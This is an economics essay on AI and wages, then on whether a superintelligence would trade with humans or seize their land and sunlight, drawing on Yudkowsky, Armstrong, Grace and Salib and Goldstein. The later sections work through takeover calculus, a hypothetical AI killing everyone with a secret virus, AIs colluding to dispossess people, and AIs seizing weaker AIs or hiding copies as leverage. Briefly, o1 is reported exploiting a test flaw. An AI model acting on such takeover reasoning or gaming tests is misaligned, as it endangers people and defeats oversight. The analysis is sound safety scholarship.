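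The economist Pascual Restrepo applies the same reasoning to a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). The amount of each kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q* / *α*

where *L* is the labour that people put into it, *Q* is the compute that AI uses for it, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. He assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that the total amount of compute grows without limit. AI can then do everything, but using it always has an opportunity cost.

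Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. He proves that AI will eventually do at least part of every type of bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

If people alone did one essential kind of work, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy. AI would therefore do some of every kind of bottleneck work, although Ricardo's theory seems to suggest that it should leave some kinds to people. Restrepo compares AI to a large country that trades with a small one but still makes both goods, as the frontier model does in the example of proofs and reviews.

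If all work is bottleneck work and everyone has the same skill, total output eventually becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H* × *α*)

Here *Q* is the total compute in the economy, *H* is the number of workers, *α* is the compute needed to replace one worker in the job where replacement takes the most compute, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Each worker adds as much output as *α* units of compute would, so the wage is *A* × *α*.

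Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and it takes 50 units of compute to replace each one. Together the workers do the work of 5,000 units. If the economy also has 5,000 units of compute, workers receive half of all income. If compute grows to 495,000 units, output rises 50-fold and the workers' share falls to 1%. Each worker's real wage still equals the output of 50 units of compute.

This puts Restrepo between the optimists and the pessimists. In his basic model, compute never becomes worthless, but its value per unit levels off, whereas Smith suggests it rises without limit. People who do supplementary work earn even less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise AI would take over that work too.

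Workers do better in an extension where AI also does scientific research. Better technology then multiplies the output of both compute and labour. Restrepo's equation implies that wages keep rising with technology in this case, although total output rises faster and labour's share still approaches zero.

Restrepo also argues that AI can't make workers as a group poorer than they were without it. If it did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to and earn their old wages. This reasoning covers total wages, so workers with particular skills could still lose. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that the argument compares full automation with no automation, so it doesn't show that workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most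 expert parts of a job.

In Restrepo's model, wages on the way to full automation also depend on whether compute or software limits automation. If AI can already do a job but compute is scarce, wages change gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, people with a skill that AI lacks can earn a large premium, but they lose it suddenly when AI learns the last task that depends on their skill.

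### Competition for land and energy

The zone without AI would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee for workers no longer holds in this case. He replies that AI would help produce more energy and make more land usable, and that the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But a tenant could lose while a landlord gains.

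Suppose a worker needs 10 units of energy a day for food, heating and transport, and an AI can do the same day's work with 1 unit. If AI needed only energy, competition would keep the worker's daily wage at or below the price of 1 unit. The worker could then afford at most a tenth of the energy they need, whatever its price.

AI also needs chips. If renting chips for a day's work costs as much as 9 units of energy, and the AI uses 1 more unit to run, replacing the worker costs the equivalent of 10 units. A worker paid that much can just get by, and could earn more than they need if chips were more expensive. This is why Smith distinguishes a shortage of compute, which protects workers, from a shortage of energy, which can starve them. He compares the danger to what happened to horses, whose owners found better uses for the land and effort needed to keep them.

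Smith thinks chips may remain a bottleneck and cites Rock's Law, according to which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman replied that companies could keep building factories anyway, including ones for older types of chip, and Smith agreed.

A limit on data centres' energy use would help workers by leaving more energy for everyone else and by making compute scarcer, which raises the ceiling on wages. When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he wrote that readers could see it as an argument for some such limit, though perhaps not a hard cap. Newman had already objected that this changes the argument, because governments, rather than comparative advantage, would then guarantee people a living.

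### Evidence on compute, prices and demand

If the world's compute could do only a small part of all human work, employers would still need most workers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. Agents can work 168 hours a week, so if each did as much per hour as a person with a 40-hour week, they would equal about 140 to 720 million workers, compared with a world workforce of more than 3 billion. This supports Smith for the next year or two. However, the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so the shortage applies mainly to the best models.

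Further growth in compute may be harder. Thompson and colleagues show that annual improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The specialized chips that run AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Econlib, an economics website, argued in May 2026 that chips can become only about 140 times denser before their components reach the size of atoms. But that figure is a ratio of lengths. If components shrank 140-fold in both length and width, chips would be about 20,000 times denser, so this limit may be much further away.

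The cost of replacing a worker can also fall while compute remains scarce, because better software reduces the amount of compute needed. If the price of compute doubles but an AI needs only a tenth as much of it, the ceiling on wages falls by 80%. According to Thompson and colleagues, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Smith concentrates on the supply of compute and gives too little weight to this effect.

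Epoch AI measured the combined result on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. At that rate, the cost in the plumber's example would fall from $10 to $0.10 an hour in less than two years.

A benchmark score is much easier to reproduce than a whole job, though. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of visual tasks that AI could already do. The study found that people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automation fell by 50% a year. Epoch AI's rate of about 92% a year is much faster, but nobody has shown that the cost of replacing people in ordinary workplaces is falling that quickly.

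Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, reports that the share of Americans of prime working age with a job is close to its record high. Software developers also make up a growing share of the workforce, although AI now writes much of their code. This counts against predictions that AI would already have caused mass unemployment. But developers still decide what to build and check the results, so their jobs don't yet show what would happen if AI were better at those tasks too.

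The ceiling on wages doesn't apply where buyers specifically want a person. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what fans pay for. Restrepo is less convinced that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as good as the world's best therapists were always available.

The economist Brian Albrecht collects evidence on this kind of demand in *You are not a horse* (2026). In one set of experiments, people valued a product more when they learned that others couldn't buy it. This exclusivity added 44% to the value of art made by people and 21% to the value of art made by AI. Albrecht also cites research in which rising incomes, rather than changing prices, explained over 75% of the long-term shift in spending from farming to manufacturing and then to services. If AI makes people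 richer, they may therefore spend more on services that involve other people.

Albrecht calculates the share of income workers would receive if AI took over 85% of the economy. If people spent the other 15% on goods and services in which human labour made up at least 30% of the value, workers would receive at least 4.5% of all income (0.15 × 0.30). If their share is about 60% now, the economy would have to become about 13 times as large for their total income to stay the same.

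Even 15% may be hard to sustain. The economist Philip Trammell, whose argument Albrecht summarizes, compares human services to the original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soda market but fell below 20% as new drinks appeared. AI could likewise invent so many new products that human services lose most of their share of spending. Money would also leave the human economy. Imas and Trammell (2026), in *What remains scarce after AGI*, observe that people who earn a living by serving each other will still buy automated goods, while machines that trade among themselves have no reason to prefer services performed by humans.

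The preference for human work is real, but nobody knows whether it could support billions of workers. The experiments measured how much people would pay for particular products, not how much of their income they would spend on human work once AI offered many more alternatives. If millions of displaced workers moved into jobs that depend on this preference, they would also push wages down.

### Moving to another skill

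All these arguments assume that workers can move to whatever work still pays. Newman doubted that people could retrain fast enough, and Smith shares the concern.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how people lose skills when they delegate work to AI. In the model, skill grows with practice and decays when an AI does the work. People delegate more as the AI's ability exceeds their own and as others around them delegate. The decay rates come from earlier studies, including one in which doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks found 21% fewer precancerous growths when working without it.

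They then gave the people in the model two skills and limited time. When AI took over only the first skill and people did nothing with the time they saved, the first skill collapsed and the second stayed the same. When people spent all of that time practising the second skill, their average ability rose slightly above its starting level. But when AI became good at both skills, people lost both, however they divided their time.

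Park and colleagues' model tracks skill rather than wages and leaves out the price of AI. People in the model delegate because the AI is better than they are, which is absolute advantage. If compute were expensive, many would keep doing the work themselves and stay in practice. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills decay but does not yet support their prediction of a sudden collapse.

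Lost skills could weaken Smith's argument even if he is right about compute. Smith imagines that AI takes over medicine for ten years, until more valuable uses for compute make human doctors the better choice again. By then, he warns, medical schools would have declined, and few people would have the skills to take the jobs back.

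## Whether a superintelligence would trade for Earth's sunlight

The argument about wages assumes that people keep their land, energy and freedom. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than all of humanity, might take these from them instead of paying them for their work.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues that a superintelligence would take Earth's sunlight. He was answering people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, many of whom claim that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone.

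He starts with how much sunlight a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth. Suppose it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson shell. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion, so leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up that share. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is about $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to someone just because they ask.

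Selling Arnault something for $77 would also be hard. Yudkowsky imagines offering him a cookie. Arnault would buy it only if he valued it at more than $77 and had no cheaper way to get one.

Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's theorem and illustrates it with two invented countries. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
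| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total labour without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total labour with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Sylvania therefore has the comparative advantage in hot dogs. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each gets the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wants with less work than making them all itself.

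This calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers will go on existing and working for Sylvania. If the hours were instead hours of sunlight on each country's land, and Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land, Freedonia would save 1 hour of light by trading and gain 50 by taking the land.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about Earth. Comparative advantage doesn't imply that people can use $77 worth of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than it could produce itself with the same sunlight. He thinks it would be odd if they could.

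The argument also depends on the superintelligence wanting all the light, not just a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects companies to build AIs like this because persistent AIs solve harder problems and earn more money. As an example of persistence, he cites o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, the software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 used another flaw in the test to start the software and make it output the answer. He adds that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that isn't lazy.

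Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that some game-playing programs don't behave this way. AlphaGo's training rewarded it for winning, regardless of the margin, and it often gives away points late in a game that it is sure to win. An AI can be very capable without taking everything it could. But this requires a goal that extra resources eventually stop helping it achieve, and even one AI without such a goal could take the sunlight if nobody stopped it.

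Other readers noted that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, and that a superintelligence that cared even slightly about people could leave them one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky agrees that it could if it wanted to. But the light would then be a gift, and people appeal to trade because they want an AI to have a reason to spare Earth even if it doesn't care about them.

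### Horses, colonists and the freedom to refuse

Yudkowsky writes that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, and it didn't lead Europeans to trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land.

Horses survived as a species. The number in the United States fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to 4.5 million in 1959. It has since recovered to more than 6 million, though people now keep horses mainly for pleasure. In Britain, the population fell from a peak of 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that employers would have kept every horse at work if horses had been cheap enough, but at that price a horse would not have earned the cost of its feed.

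Horses are an imperfect comparison, because they never traded with anyone. Their owners decided what work they did and when to sell them. Ricardo's theorem compares trade with being left alone, so it assumes each party owns itself and can refuse to trade.

One response to Yudkowsky's essay changes Ricardo's example to show why this matters. Suppose a dictator of England conquered Portugal. The dictator would still want to divide the work efficiently, according to comparative advantage, and might well have the Portuguese make wine and the English make cloth. Total output could be as high as under free trade, but the Portuguese would get only what the dictator chose to give them. They would have lost the freedom to refuse to trade, which had guaranteed that they wouldn't be worse off than on their own.

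The colonial comparison fits the theorem better because Native Americans did trade with Europeans. They sold furs and deerskins, their shell beads (wampum) were at times legal currency in Massachusetts, and colonists bought large areas of land from them. However, many of these purchases were deceptive or forced, and colonists also took much land without paying. Europeans gained from trade compared with having no contact, as Ricardo's theory predicts. But they could gain still more by taking the land, and trading partners strong enough to keep their land in one generation could lose it in the next.

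### When taking pays

A party that cares only about its own wealth should take another's resources if

*R* − *C* > *G*

where *R* is what the resources are worth to it, *C* is the cost of taking them and *G* is what it would gain from continued trade. The cost includes weapons, damage to the resources, the risk of defeat and any retaliation by others.

Suppose Earth's light is worth 100 units a year to a superintelligence, and a takeover has a one-time cost.

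| Years ahead | Value of the light (*R*) | Cost of taking it (*C*) | Net gain from taking | Gain from trade (*G*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 12,000 | −2,000 | 500 | Trade |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 500 | Take |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Trade |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 12,000 | 88,000 | 5,000 | Take |

More valuable trade can prevent a takeover when the decision is close, as in the third row. But a takeover that isn't worthwhile for 100 years of sunlight may be worthwhile for 1,000, because the superintelligence only has to take over once and the light keeps arriving. An AI that cares about the distant future is therefore more dangerous in this respect than an impatient one.

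Stuart Armstrong had made a similar argument in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, using hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used.

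Armstrong then supposes that the person can make 100 videos a day and that the universe lasts only one day. He calculates that the AI would try to seize the person's energy even with only a one in 50,000 chance of success. The million joules at stake would make 50,000 videos, so at those odds the AI could expect to gain one video. The calculation leaves out the trade that the AI would lose by trying. Trade saves it 10 joules on each of 100 videos, or 1,000 joules, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in 1,000. Any energy used in fighting would raise that threshold, but the AI would still accept very poor odds.

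Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have some protection, but doesn't protect them by itself.

An AI that can do a job itself can gain no more from trading for the work than the resources it saves by not doing it. In the example, that limit is 20 joules per video, even if the person gives the videos away. If the AI can take people's resources without effort or risk, trade is better for it only when people use those resources to do work that would otherwise require resources the AI values more. When both sides run on the same resource, such as energy, people would have to use it more efficiently than the AI does. This would be an absolute advantage, as Yudkowsky implies in his remark about $77 of sunlight.

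A commenter in a 2010 forum discussion described two further problems. A superintelligence might use more resources sending a request to slow-thinking humans and waiting for the result than doing the work itself. The delay would reduce *G*, possibly to zero. It might also be able to build a better trading partner out of the atoms that people are made of, so those atoms would add to *R*.

### Why people don't trade with ants

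Katja Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, thinks the usual explanation for why humans don't trade with ants is wrong. That explanation is that ants have nothing to offer, and that if they did, people could simply take it. People who expect a superintelligence to ignore offers of trade often make this comparison.

Ants could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, mend small cracks, chase away other insects and stay out of people's kitchens. Nobody can get these services by force, because killing the ants would yield only some dirt and crumbs. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day and might work for about $5 worth of sugar. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, the colony could carry away about 70 grams a day, enough to keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs.

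In her view, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI systems can communicate with people, so the first obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

Grace shows that a large gap in power doesn't by itself make trade pointless. But the creatures in her examples can provide services of some value and own almost nothing, so *G* is positive and *R* is close to zero. When people want to build on land where ants live, they destroy the nest. If people and ants could communicate, the builders might pay the ants to move, but no more than it would cost to remove them by force. A superintelligence could likewise offer people something to leave, but it would offer less as its weapons improved.

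Grace also concedes that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. At that point, people would be less useful to AI than ants could be to people.

### Contracts and the cost of war

In the arguments above, people can influence the superintelligence's choice only by being useful. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could make trade better than conflict for both sides. They weren't responding to Yudkowsky, whose essay appeared the month after Barnett (2024) shared their draft in a post of the same title.

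Salib and Goldstein consider AIs whose goals conflict with people's and whose power is roughly human-level, though it could be considerably higher or lower. Under current law, such an AI is its owner's property, and a company that disliked the AI's goals could delete or retrain it. The AI would therefore have little to lose by attacking, and people who expected an attack would want to strike first.

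The model gives each side points for each outcome. The peaceful choice is to leave the other side alone when there are no contracts and to trade when there are.

| | Both choose peace | Only one attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without contracts | 3,000 each | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 1,000 each |
| With contracts | More than 5,000 each after 1,667 exchanges | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 1,000 each |

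Without contracts, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack wouldn't solve it, because after a successful attack there might be no court to sue in.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In the model, each side earns 3 points per exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges it has more than an attack would have brought. Rights would also give the AI something to lose, which would make fines and other penalties effective. Peace still isn't certain, because each side would attack if it expected the other to.

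The result depends on how patient the two sides are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, or valuing later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 points. Trade can exceed 5,000 points only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. A 0.1% risk that the relationship breaks down after each exchange would have the same effect as a 0.1% discount.

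The model also gives the winner of a war a fixed prize, while the gains from trade keep growing. If the winner could keep using what it captured, the prize would grow too. Repeated trade would then prevent war only if the AI gained more from trading than from the captured resources, after subtracting its losses from fighting.

The losses a war would cause can protect people even if their work is worth nothing. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than that. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, the AI could expect about 98% from fighting and people about 1%. Both would still prefer a peaceful division that left people with between about 1% and 2%.

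Earth's share of the Sun's light is far smaller than that, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument. If attacking Earth gave a superintelligence even a one in a billion chance of losing everything, the expected loss would be about twice the value of Earth's light. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has no reason to, because even a small loss would outweigh the benefit.

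However, Earth's sunlight is one part in 2.2 billion of the supply only for a superintelligence that can already collect the rest. An AI still confined to Earth would be fighting over nearly everything within its reach. Another reader added that extra energy early on would let it send more probes and reach stars before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. Defeating people would also stop them from building a rival AI. By the time Earth's light became a trivial share of its energy supply, people might have no way to threaten it.

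Costa Rica is also safer than Earth because, as Armstrong notes, most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to rebuild and bring under its control. A government would also struggle to win public support for such a war. A superintelligence that wanted only light and raw materials would have neither problem.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could all hurt each other, so the findings don't show how trade would affect a party that could win a war with almost no losses.

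### A very large gap in power

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile for very powerful AIs, and even to become more valuable under the right conditions. A more capable AI gives up more when it spends time on minor tasks, so it has more reason to pay someone else to do them.

Armstrong's example shows why this may not be enough. Suppose the AI becomes twice as efficient at everything, so that it needs 2.5 joules to make a hamburger and 10 to make a video. Buying a video for two hamburgers now saves it 5 joules instead of 10, which is still enough to make half a video. But if it took the person's 10,000 joules, it could now make 1,000 videos with them instead of 500.

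Like Smith, Salib and Goldstein distinguish between a shortage of chips, which can protect people, and a shortage of energy, which can starve them. In their example, an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers has too few chips, so it might pay people to maintain its servers and keep its chips for mathematics. They accept that if the AI were short of energy instead, it would do better to seize the power supply.

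Some people hope that a powerful AI would overcome an energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors. But it could use the new energy to make more chips, much as Newman suggested in his exchange with Smith about wages. It might then run short of land or raw materials, which people also need. Trade is secure only if the AI's scarcest resource is always one that people can do without.

People could also try to ensure that an AI would lose a lot by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. The system would work as long as the AI needed the chip factories and couldn't disable the system first.

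Salib and Goldstein agree that none of this would restrain an AI of unlimited power, which could attack while losing almost nothing and would not need to trade. If the first AI that people consider for rights is strong enough, they write, "We are dead either way." They disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about how much power an AI would need to reach that point and how likely AIs are to spend a long period with less.

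Readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued over the same question. One described an AI that secretly builds a virus or swarms of microscopic machines and kills everyone before anyone can respond, so that it would lose almost nothing by fighting. Another replied that such technology would develop gradually and spread widely, giving people time to build defences. The first answered that nobody has a theory that predicts how much more capable an AI becomes as developers invest more in it, so a sudden jump is possible. Contracts and deterrents could protect people for a long time if progress is gradual, but they may never take effect if it is sudden.

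### Protection by rival AIs

Even if people couldn't deter an attack, other AIs might. One of Yudkowsky's critics expects a future with many AIs of different abilities, since running the most capable model for every task would be wasteful. An AI that seized people's property would set a precedent that others could later use against it, and potential trading partners would trust it less. The weaker AIs in particular would have reason to defend everyone's property, because theirs could be seized next.

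Another reader answered that the AIs would only have to agree on a new system in which people own nothing and AIs keep everything they produce. Superintelligences might find this easy, especially if many of them shared the same goals or had merged. The critic replied that there may be no natural line between owners who would keep their property and owners who would lose it. Some AIs would be less productive than others, and some people might have improved their own intelligence, so a rule against unproductive owners could threaten many AIs too.

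The protection therefore depends on whether other AIs believe that an AI that attacks people would treat anyone weak the same way. If they do, the weaker ones should resist it. If they think people are a special case, they have little reason to get involved and may even want a share of what the attacker seizes.

A similar disagreement arose over alien superintelligences. One reader suggested that an AI could use few resources to spare people and thereby show aliens that it is trustworthy. Someone else objected that killing people would only mean betraying a party that cooperates no matter what others do. The reply was that any agent that feared being seen the same way would then trust the AI less.

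### A weaker AI facing a stronger one

The condition for taking also applies when the weaker party is an AI. The weaker AI is worse off than people in one respect, because it runs on hardware that the stronger AI could use immediately.

In the example of proofs and reviews, suppose the models work 10 hours a day. Trading 10 proofs at 20 reviews each gives the frontier model's owner a net gain equivalent to 100 reviews a day. Seizing the small model and its hardware would give the owner 500 reviews a day without providing any proofs in return. If the frontier model needed only 1.5 times as much hardware as the small one, it could run on the seized hardware instead and do 667. Seizure would therefore yield 400 to 567 more reviews a day than trade, enough to make up for a one-time loss of 20,000 reviews in 35 to 50 days. Even if the owner bargained up to the limit of 50 reviews per proof, trade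 would yield a net gain of only 400 reviews a day, still less than seizure.

Today, the law prevents such a seizure because the small model and its hardware belong to a company that can sue. If AIs acted for themselves and no court could control them, the weaker one would need allies. Suppose the strongest AI has 40% of all computing power and takes 5% from a weaker one, while the other AIs hold the remaining 55%. If the others retaliated and destroyed more than an eighth of the strongest AI's original computing power, it would lose more than it had gained. If the strongest AI already had 95%, the others probably could not do that much damage.

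A weaker AI has some defences that people lack. It doesn't need a planet's climate and food supply, and it can hide copies of itself elsewhere. But a stronger AI may be able to learn the weaker one's skills from its past work, as in distillation, and would then have no further reason to trade with it.

The weaker AI is safest if it holds something that can't be taken by force, such as encrypted research data that it would erase if attacked, leaving the attacker with only its hardware. But once the stronger AI has bought the data, it no longer needs the weaker AI, which therefore has to keep discovering things that the stronger AI would rather buy than work out for itself.
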